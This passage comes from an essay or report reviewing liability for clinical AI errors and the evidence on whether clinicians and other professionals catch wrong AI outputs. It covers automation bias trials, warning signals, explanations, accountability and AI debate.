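|---|---|---|
| The radiologist reads the scan, then the tool checks it | The radiologist | The radiologist, for the reading |
| The tool moves suspicious scans up the queue, and the radiologist fully reads every scan | The radiologist | The radiologist for the reading; the hospital for harm from a delay in the queue |
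| The tool drafts a "clear" report, and the radiologist has one minute to approve it | The radiologist formally, but the tool in most cases | The hospital, for the time it allowed; the developer, if the tool did worse than promised |
| The tool clears the scan, and no radiologist sees it | The tool | The hospital and the developer |

The original radiologist looked at the scan and agreed with the tool, and both missed the bleed. Under such a scheme, the radiologist would still answer for the error if the hospital had allowed enough time for a proper reading. If the radiologist had only one minute, the hospital would bear most of the responsibility for the same error.

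A scheme like this works only if the level reflects how people actually use the tool. Lawton and colleagues point out that developers can bring a system to market more cheaply and quickly if they present it as support for clinicians rather than as a diagnostic tool. That gives developers a reason to overstate the clinician's role. A hospital could likewise call one minute of approval a "full reading". To apply the scheme fairly, somebody would need to check how long radiologists spend on each scan and how often they disagree with the tool.

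Responsibility could also depend on the stage at which the problem arose. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) proposes assigning duties for each stage in the life of a clinical AI system, along with ways to investigate incidents and compensate patients. Agyei calls it an "accountability vacuum" when nobody has clearly assigned these duties or nobody carries them out. A vacuum can exist even when a law covers the harm, for example because no one at the hospital has the job of checking the tool after an update. This approach complements dividing responsibility for a decision according to the tool's role, because it helps to find the person who should have noticed the fault earlier.

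### Less careful professionals

Critics worry that professionals will check less carefully if somebody else pays for their mistakes. A radiologist who knows that the developer will compensate the patient has one less reason to look again at a scan the AI has marked as clear. There is little direct evidence on whether professionals behave this way with AI, and most findings on whether accountability makes people more vigilant come from other settings.

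The risk depends on what a reform removes. The AMA wants to protect physicians who use a product as intended, which would leave a radiologist exposed to liability for using a triage tool to rule out bleeds. A doctor who didn't have to pay damages could still lose a licence or face the patient's family. A hospital that pays nothing when its doctors are overworked has little financial reason to give them more time. Moving some of the cost to the hospital might slightly weaken the doctor's incentive while strengthening that of the hospital, which controls the workload.

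Some doctors want to keep the responsibility for reasons other than incentives. The physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome are tasks AI can't take over, however accurate it becomes (UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their article). Someone who accepts this argument can still hold the hospital responsible for choosing a bad tool.

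### Organisations that hide behind the system

When several parties share responsibility, each can blame another, and the patient may get no answer from any of them. The developer might blame the hospital's settings, the hospital the radiologist, and the radiologist the tool. In Medical Brief's report, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen warns of this blame-shifting and says the parties may already have shifted liability between them by contract. Patients could also struggle to get information about how a product works. In an Alabama case Bettelheim describes, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

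According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the AMA's framework therefore targets indemnification clauses, under which one party agrees to cover another's losses. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under existing case law, when a party fails to keep or disclose information it controls, a court may assume that the information would have hurt that party's case. A hospital that deleted the tool's logs would then gain nothing by saying that nobody could know what happened. Berz would keep the clinician legally accountable for decisions, but would also require institutions to validate the systems they use.

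A simpler protection is to name someone inside each organisation. NHS rules already do something similar with clinical safety officers. Without a named person, "the hospital is responsible" can mean that a patient who writes to the complaints department gets a reply that no one in charge of the tool has read. But a named officer with no budget and no power to suspend the tool would be another moral crumple zone.

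### Uses that developers cannot foresee

Developers object that they can't answer for everything customers do with their products. For example, a developer may have tested a head-scan tool on adults in emergency departments, while a hospital uses it on children. If the hospital ignored a clear warning, most of the responsibility should move to the hospital, because it made the choice that led to the harm.

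Some misuse is easy to predict, though. A busy radiologist will be tempted to treat "clear" as proof that there is no bleed, whatever the instructions say. A developer that knows this can change how the screen presents the result, or check whether radiologists spend less time on unflagged scans. It can't fairly claim that a warning in the manual is enough to fulfil its duty when it has predicted the misuse.

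The objection is stronger for a general language model, which one hospital might use to summarise records and another to suggest drug doses. Its developer can't test every use, while each hospital knows what it intends to do with the model. The objection is weaker for a company that chooses the medical use itself. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has taken out malpractice insurance, and Anderson thinks this may be a sign that more technology companies will accept some of the liability.

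## Whether professionals can tell when an AI output is wrong

The four views differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about how often professionals notice AI errors. If professionals notice most errors, requiring them to check every output will protect people, and it is fairer to blame them for the errors they miss. If they notice few, Green is right that this requirement gives a false sense of security. Professionals can also make things worse by rejecting a correct output.

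### When checking reduces errors

Suppose an AI tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A professional checks every output, corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrides a share *f* of the right ones. A final decision is then wrong either because the professional missed an AI error or because the professional overrode a right output. The final error rate is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

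The table shows what happens over 1,000 outputs if the professional corrects half of the tool's errors (*d* = 50%) and overrides 3% of its correct outputs (*f* = 3%).

| Tool's error rate | Errors before checking | Errors corrected | Right outputs overridden | Errors after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 24 | 124 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| 5.7% | 57 | 28 | 28 | 57 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 29 | 39 |
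| 1% | 10 | 5 | 30 | 35 |

A professional who corrects half of a tool's wrong outputs (*d* = 50%) and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct ones (*f* = 3%) would cut the error rate from 10% to 7.7% with a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, but raise it from 2% to 3.9% with a tool that is wrong 2% of the time. Checking reduces errors only if the tool's error rate is above *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 5.7%. Even with a perfect tool, the error rate would be 3%, because the professional would still override 3% of its outputs.

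The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they often aren't equally harmful. An unnecessary second scan does far less harm than a missed bleed. If failing to correct an AI error did ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, the break-even point would fall to about 0.6%, and checking the 2% tool would be well worth it.

It also assumes that a professional who rejects a wrong output arrives at the right answer. That is true of a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, but when there are several possible diagnoses, a doctor who rejects a wrong one may replace it with another wrong one.

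The assumption most likely to fail is that *d* and *f* stay the same as the tool improves. Developers will probably fix the obvious errors first, leaving those that professionals also find hard. Professionals may also lose practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared the two periods, so something else may have caused the drop. But professionals who learn that a tool is reliable may override it less often, which would lower *f*.

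As tools improve, professionals have to become much more selective about overriding them. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, someone who catches half its errors can override about one right output in 100 before they add more errors than they remove. If the tool is wrong only 0.5% of the time, that limit falls to about one in 400. Professionals should still check good tools, since a low overall error rate can hide a high one for some patients. A doctor who overrides only for a definite reason, such as a mistyped blood pressure, will rarely replace a right answer with a wrong one.

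### A trial of doctors trained in AI literacy

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors trained in AI would notice errors in a language model's advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual reference sources.

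Half of the physicians could see the model's own recommendations, and the other half could see versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group was which then scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 20. The first group also ranked the right diagnosis first more often, at 90.5% compared with 76.1%.

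Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the whole gap came from those three, the physicians scored about 23 points lower on them. Reading the bad advice probably had an even larger effect, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped doctors deal with the planted errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of one way to make doctors check more carefully, can't show this either, because all 72 of its participants had AI training too.

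The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians given flawed advice scored lower than they would have on their own. The three sound recommendations may have helped them more than the three bad ones hurt. Half the cases contained a planted error, a far higher rate than a hospital should accept from a tool in use. Still, the result shows that 20 hours of training did not make wrong advice harmless.

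### Experience in the field

Experience in their own field gives professionals some protection against wrong AI outputs, but studies disagree about how much. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of cancer risk, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have increased the radiologists' trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

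When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct 20% of the time, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 46%.

The supposed AI was wrong on 30% of the mammograms. The formula gives an error rate of about 38% for the least experienced radiologists, who caught few of the AI's errors and rejected about a fifth of its correct suggestions. For the most experienced, the rate was about 29%, barely better than the AI's. But Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers didn't compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. The radiologists might have made some of these mistakes anyway.

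Kim and colleagues compared radiologists' readings with and without AI to test whether they would start to see a brain aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of a blood vessel, where the AI had wrongly marked one. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as normal without AI, but only seven with the false mark. The most experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal both with and without the mark.

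Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found an equally sharp contrast between senior and junior trainees in a study of 20 trainee radiologists in Turkey. The trainees read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Senior trainees, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, recommended the right next step almost as often when the estimate was wrong as when it was right. Junior trainees did much worse. In cancer cases where the AI's estimate was too low, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

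| Study | What the figures measure | Least experienced group | Most experienced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct category, with right and then wrong AI suggestions | 80% → 20% | 82% → 46% |
| Kim and colleagues | Readings rated normal, without AI and then with a false AI finding | 63% → 23% | 63% → 63% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct next step, with right and then wrong AI estimates | 77% → 45% | 91% → 89% |

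The experienced readers in the two later studies may have had an easier job. The wrong risk estimates in the Turkish study were off by at least 33 percentage points, so a trainee who knew the subject could see they made no sense. Each false aneurysm mark pointed to a particular spot, where an experienced reader could recognise a harmless variation in the vessels.

When an AI misses a cancer, the radiologist has no flagged area to inspect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements as they read mammograms. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and readers looked at the cancer less often and for less time. The "clear" result on the head scan was the same kind of error. A radiologist who is good at dismissing false alarms may be much worse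 at catching misses.

The pattern also appears outside radiology. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cite a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate when given wrong AI advice than when given none. They also report that juniors and non-specialists are more likely to agree with an AI error. Hospitals may therefore get the least protection from checking when a junior doctor is alone at night, which is when they might most want a tool's help.

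### Professionals and AI working together

A professional can be misled by some AI errors and still do better with AI than without it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on this. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

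On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help. That was worse than the AI alone, so their corrections introduced more errors than they fixed. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising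 when to trust their own opinion over the AI's.

If professionals are worst at correcting the systems that outperform them, human checking would become less effective as AI improves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average.

However, the experiments may underestimate what people can learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. A typical experiment had one session of 30 cases and no practice. Results tended to be better when participants got feedback, but the difference was uncertain, and no experiment had varied feedback to test its effect.

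This is a fair criticism of the experiments, though many professionals don't get reliable feedback either. A radiologist who clears a scan may never hear that the patient later went to another hospital with a bleed.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first randomised trials of a language model as a diagnostic aid. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Although GPT-4 alone scored 92%, the physicians who could use it scored 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

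A trial with a newer model, GPT-5, had a better result. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, most of them in France. They counted an answer as right if the clinician's top three diagnoses included the correct one. Clinicians without AI were right 37.2% of the time. Those with AI answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answer, and their final answers were right 57.5% of the time. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time.

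The clinicians' main problem was failing to accept good advice. In 178 cases the clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, and the clinician corrected the answer in only 85. If GPT-5's accuracy in the trial matched its overall score, the formula implies that clinicians ended up wrong in at least a quarter of the cases where GPT-5 was right. Someone who rejects a quarter of a tool's right outputs and corrects half of its wrong ones improves on the tool only if it is wrong more than a third of the time.

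Bad advice seems to have done little damage. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the clinician saw an incorrect suggestion. That probably understates the risk, because the 69 seem to include answers where GPT-5 agreed with the clinician, which bad advice could not have made wrong. The AI group's first answers were also right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. Clinicians in the AI group may have put less effort into a first answer if they knew that a suggestion was coming.

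The kidney cases favoured the AI because each supplied the relevant facts in writing and had a single diagnosis. On a ward, the doctor often knows something that nobody has typed in. Bentegeac and colleagues don't think the trial justifies replacing clinicians with AI.

Evidence from real patients is much stronger for tools that find things in images. A Swedish trial of breast screening, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, AI raised the share found to have precancerous growths from 40.4% to 54.8%.

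So doctors and AI can do better together even though doctors miss some of the AI's errors. But these trials measured the final result, not how often doctors corrected the AI. The Swedish radiologists might have caught most of its mistakes or hardly any, and a hospital with a worse tool would need to know which.

It is also hard to tell from medical records whether doctors check AI outputs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who hadn't. A computer analysis could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors made the same mistakes.

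### Grading, hiring and lending

Experiments outside medicine suggest that people often struggle to oversee AI at all, because they either redo its work or follow their own preferences. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had experience of grading students. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the grades an AI model had given to 82 answers.

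In all four groups, most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their grade with the AI's, which left them about 15 seconds per answer. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. Afterwards they proposed focusing on the answers where an error was most likely or would do most harm, such as unusual answers, those with very high or low marks, and those from students just below the pass mark.

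Regrading everything is a natural response when people don't know where an AI system tends to fail, but it removes most of the benefit of using AI.

Some participants also found it easier to raise a grade the AI had set too low than to lower one it had set too high. One felt bad about taking points away from students, while another got satisfaction from finding points the AI had wrongly withheld. How many errors a person catches may therefore depend on whom the correction would hurt. The workshops were about designing better screens for overseers, so they provide no figures for how many wrong grades people caught.

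The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on hiring and lending, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay money or keep it. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done more sums or repaid more.

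Some professionals chose without help. Others saw recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference, as the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory, generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that tendency, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

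Yet they didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. So they rejected a lot of useful advice and still picked up the AI's bias.

The experiment also shows that "wrong" can mean inaccurate or discriminatory. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, so a professional who followed it would often have picked the better performer but discriminated in doing so. In interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. It is hard for professionals to catch wrong outputs if nobody has told them whether a profitable but discriminatory choice counts as wrong. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact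 of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### AI specialists and domain professionals as checkers

None of these studies compared AI specialists with domain professionals at catching errors in the same outputs. In the grading workshops, computer science students checked a programming test and psychologists checked a psychology exam, so everyone was a domain expert in the subject they graded. The Joint Research Centre brought in 14 researchers on fair AI only to discuss the results and possible remedies, not to check the recommendations.

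The kidney trial comes closest to a comparison. Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference in how much GPT-5's suggestions helped clinicians who used language models every day and those who never did. This is weak evidence against familiarity with AI making people better at using it, because the trial was too small to detect differences between such groups. Using a chatbot every day also doesn't make a doctor an AI specialist.

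The radiology studies give some support to the view that domain expertise matters more than AI expertise for checking individual cases, since the more experienced readers were misled less often by wrong outputs, without any AI training. But an AI specialist who knew where a tool usually failed might do surprisingly well on cases where those failures were visible. Nobody has tested this.

A trial to settle whether professionals can tell when an output is wrong would need to use a tool's real outputs, with errors about as common as they are in practice. If half the outputs were wrong, participants would soon become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. The researchers would also need to know the right answers from another source, such as later scans, and keep them from the participants.

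They could then randomly assign radiologists to read the same scans without AI, with AI, or with AI after training in that tool's known failures. A fourth group, made up of AI specialists with the tool's full test results, would check the same outputs. Judging the specialists only on reading scans would be unfair, so the radiologists and the specialists should also search the records of several thousand outputs for a hidden fault, such as a miss rate that doubled after the hospital bought a new scanner.

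To tell a group that catches 50% of errors from one that catches 60%, the trial would need about 390 wrong outputs per group, and more if the same people judged many of them. If 10% of outputs were wrong, each group would have to judge about 3,900 outputs in total. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the 22 physicians given flawed advice faced at most 66 planted errors in total.

The researchers would also have to report separately the errors people caught and the correct outputs they overrode. Suppose training raised the share of errors that radiologists caught from 50% to 60%, but also made them more suspicious, so that they overrode 5% of correct outputs instead of 3%. With a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, their final error rate would rise from 7.7% to 8.5%. The training would still look like a success in a trial that counted only the errors they caught.

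## What helps professionals check better

A hospital that wants its radiologists to catch more of an AI tool's errors can train them, and it can also change what they see on the screen, when they see it and what they will have to explain afterwards. Some of these measures make better use of the radiologists' own expertise, while others require them to trust a second AI system.

### Warning signals

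A warning signal marks the outputs most likely to be wrong, so that professionals can check those most carefully. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a signal with 72 physicians already trained to use language models. Each physician worked through six written cases and could open ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors.

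One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw its accuracy on standard medical tests and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the gap between physicians given sound advice and those given flawed advice in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

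Three models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and software averaged the ratings to set the light. According to the trial's registry record, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three models were 100% confident, and orange otherwise. The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them was checking its own advice.

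The 7.6 points are an average over cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong, so they don't show how many more errors the physicians rejected. The trial also can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure.

The planted errors may have been unusually easy for the raters to spot because GPT-5.1 hadn't made them. In a hospital, most errors would be the model's own, and a model may assign just as much confidence to its own mistake on a second check. The other two models may make the same mistake if they were trained on similar text.

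Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A checking system flags 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. It gives the other 830 answers a green light, and 20 of those (2.4%) are wrong. If the checking system shares most of the model's blind spots, it might flag only 30 of the wrong answers and the same 90 right ones. Then 70 of the 880 green-lit answers (8%) are wrong. A doctor sees the same green light in both cases, and may check those answers less carefully than they would without the checking system.

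Doctors don't need technical knowledge to check an output more carefully when they see a red light. But an AI specialist has to measure how often a green light is wrong, and do so again whenever one of the models changes.

Warning people that AI makes mistakes takes little effort, but it doesn't always help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found in three experiments in a medical context that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases. But a similar warning made no difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending. A general warning also doesn't help a doctor decide which output to doubt.

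### Explanations and citations

An explanation should let a professional see why a tool gave its answer and notice if the reason is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, sometimes with help from AI models they had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

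In one experiment, biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and chance could explain the 2.2-point difference. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that explanations failed to help clinicians recognise the bias.

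Newer experiments have mostly had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The explanations seem to have made people more willing to agree with the AI, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

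*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the areas it based its prediction on. The extra gain from highlighting was too small to distinguish from chance.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians became more confident after seeing explanations, but their reliance on the AI didn't change significantly. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from practice, because they were doing the task for the third time.

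*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, includes a more encouraging study, in which clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Experience may also help. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a set of experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

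Citations look more promising than most explanations, because a professional can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the system's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

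The table shows what they did when either they or the system had the right answer, but not both.

| | Physician thought a source supported the system's answer | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician wrong at first | Switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) | Switched in 17 of 50 (34%) |
| System wrong, physician right at first | Kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%) | Kept it in 23 of 25 (92%) |

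The 35% is worrying, but trusting an answer that seemed to have support was usually sensible, because the system was right in 121 of those 144 disagreements. The physicians may have lost more by being too sceptical when they saw no supporting source. The system was still right in 50 of those 75 disagreements, but they switched to its answer in only 17 of the 50.

The figures for wrong answers come from just 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign good and bad citations. Physicians may have been most inclined to see support when they were already unsure. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations. Still, it identifies a real way that citations can mislead. A source can discuss the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that settles the question.

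Other evidence is more favourable to citations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone, which may explain some of these differences. Checking is easier for a legal citation, but not for a scan marked clear, where the tool has nothing to highlight.

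Professionals need only expertise in their field to read a source, but it takes an AI specialist to find out whether a highlighted area or a written reason reflects how the tool reached its answer.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

If professionals decide before they see the AI's answer, the answer can't influence their first judgement, and any disagreement prompts them to look again. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged whether defendants were guilty and saw wrong assessments from a supposed AI system. They were less accurate when they saw the assessment before judging than when they saw it afterwards.

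Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer doesn't protect people who then change their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, and then saw an AI estimate. Across 560 assessments, the AI led them to move their estimate across an important 25% threshold 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. Time pressure didn't make switches from right to wrong more common, but when they did happen, it made the experts' estimates less accurate.

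*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested three ways of delaying an AI system's advice on whether two photographs show the same person. None significantly improved overall accuracy compared with showing the advice immediately. People who had to ask for the advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

The main drawback is the extra time. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 scans in a shift at six minutes each, which takes six hours. If the tool marks 57 of them clear and the radiologist can safely spend four minutes on each of those, the tool saves nearly two hours. Reading every scan before seeing the tool's result would lose that whole saving, while doing so for a random one in ten would lose only about 11 minutes of it.

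Having radiologists read a random sample of scans before seeing the tool's result would protect few patients directly, but it would give the hospital a record of their initial readings. Once the hospital knew which scans really showed a bleed, its AI team could work out how often radiologists corrected the tool and how often the tool misled them. The sample would also keep radiologists in practice at reading scans without help.

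Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's suggestions is harder during a conversation with a patient. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors carry out 260 simulated consultations, some with AI suggestions on the screen throughout. With the AI, doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without it, and consultations took 10.7% longer. Doctors who waited until the end to see the suggestions would avoid the AI's influence during the consultation, but they would also miss the questions it might have prompted them to ask.

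When the AI was wrong, the first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time among doctors who could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time among those who couldn't. Much of the agreement therefore did not come from deferring to the AI. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. The research team also had a link to the company that makes the system.

### Personal accountability

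If people check more carefully when they are answerable, that is a reason to hold the individual professional responsible. In the 1990s, psychologists began using simulated flying tasks to test whether being answerable has this effect. In an experiment reported in *Automation*, written for NASA, Skitka gave students a computer aid that sometimes issued wrong instructions. The students knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate, yet on average they followed about four of the six wrong instructions.

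Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that people made fewer automation bias errors when they expected to account for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it. But the researchers made that comparison after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

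A later experiment supports the original finding. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an automated decision aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but holding students accountable removed the difference.

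*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of what regulators tend to do, and its results are less encouraging. In the study, 93 people, mostly students, chose five of ten job applicants using AI ratings, some of which were wrong. One group was warned that similar systems had made errors. Another was told that EU data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

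The warned group checked the ratings more thoroughly than a control group, but the group told about its legal responsibility did not. Both groups also learned that they had to verify the ratings, according to the instructions reproduced in *Check the box!*. The warned group may have checked more because only it had a reason to expect mistakes. People who checked more also chose better applicants, though this doesn't prove that checking caused the better choices.

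So accountability has worked best when people expected to explain how accurate their decisions were, or already felt responsible for checking. Reminding them of their legal responsibility has not been enough. No experiment here tested the threat of a lawsuit or of losing a licence, the consequences that most arguments about individual responsibility refer to. A registered experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is testing whether accountability for AI errors changes how much people rely on a forecasting tool. It runs until December 2027.

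*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. The US medical boards' policy of recording a reason for each rejection adds such work. A hospital could avoid this by asking doctors for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not they accepted the output.

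Studies that test students with nothing at stake may also overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker or no evidence of the bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own work.

### Debates between AI systems

Unlike the aids described so far, debate is meant for people who could not judge the case themselves, even given time. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which made the better argument. The hope is that each system will expose the other's mistakes, as opposing lawyers do in court.

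In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested whether following a debate between two AIs helps people answer questions about a text they can't read. The AIs could read the text and quote from it, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine. Human judges who followed a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without one.

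Some of that gain came from learning more about the text, so a fairer comparison is between a debate and a single adviser who may be wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues made this comparison with people arguing instead of AI systems. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

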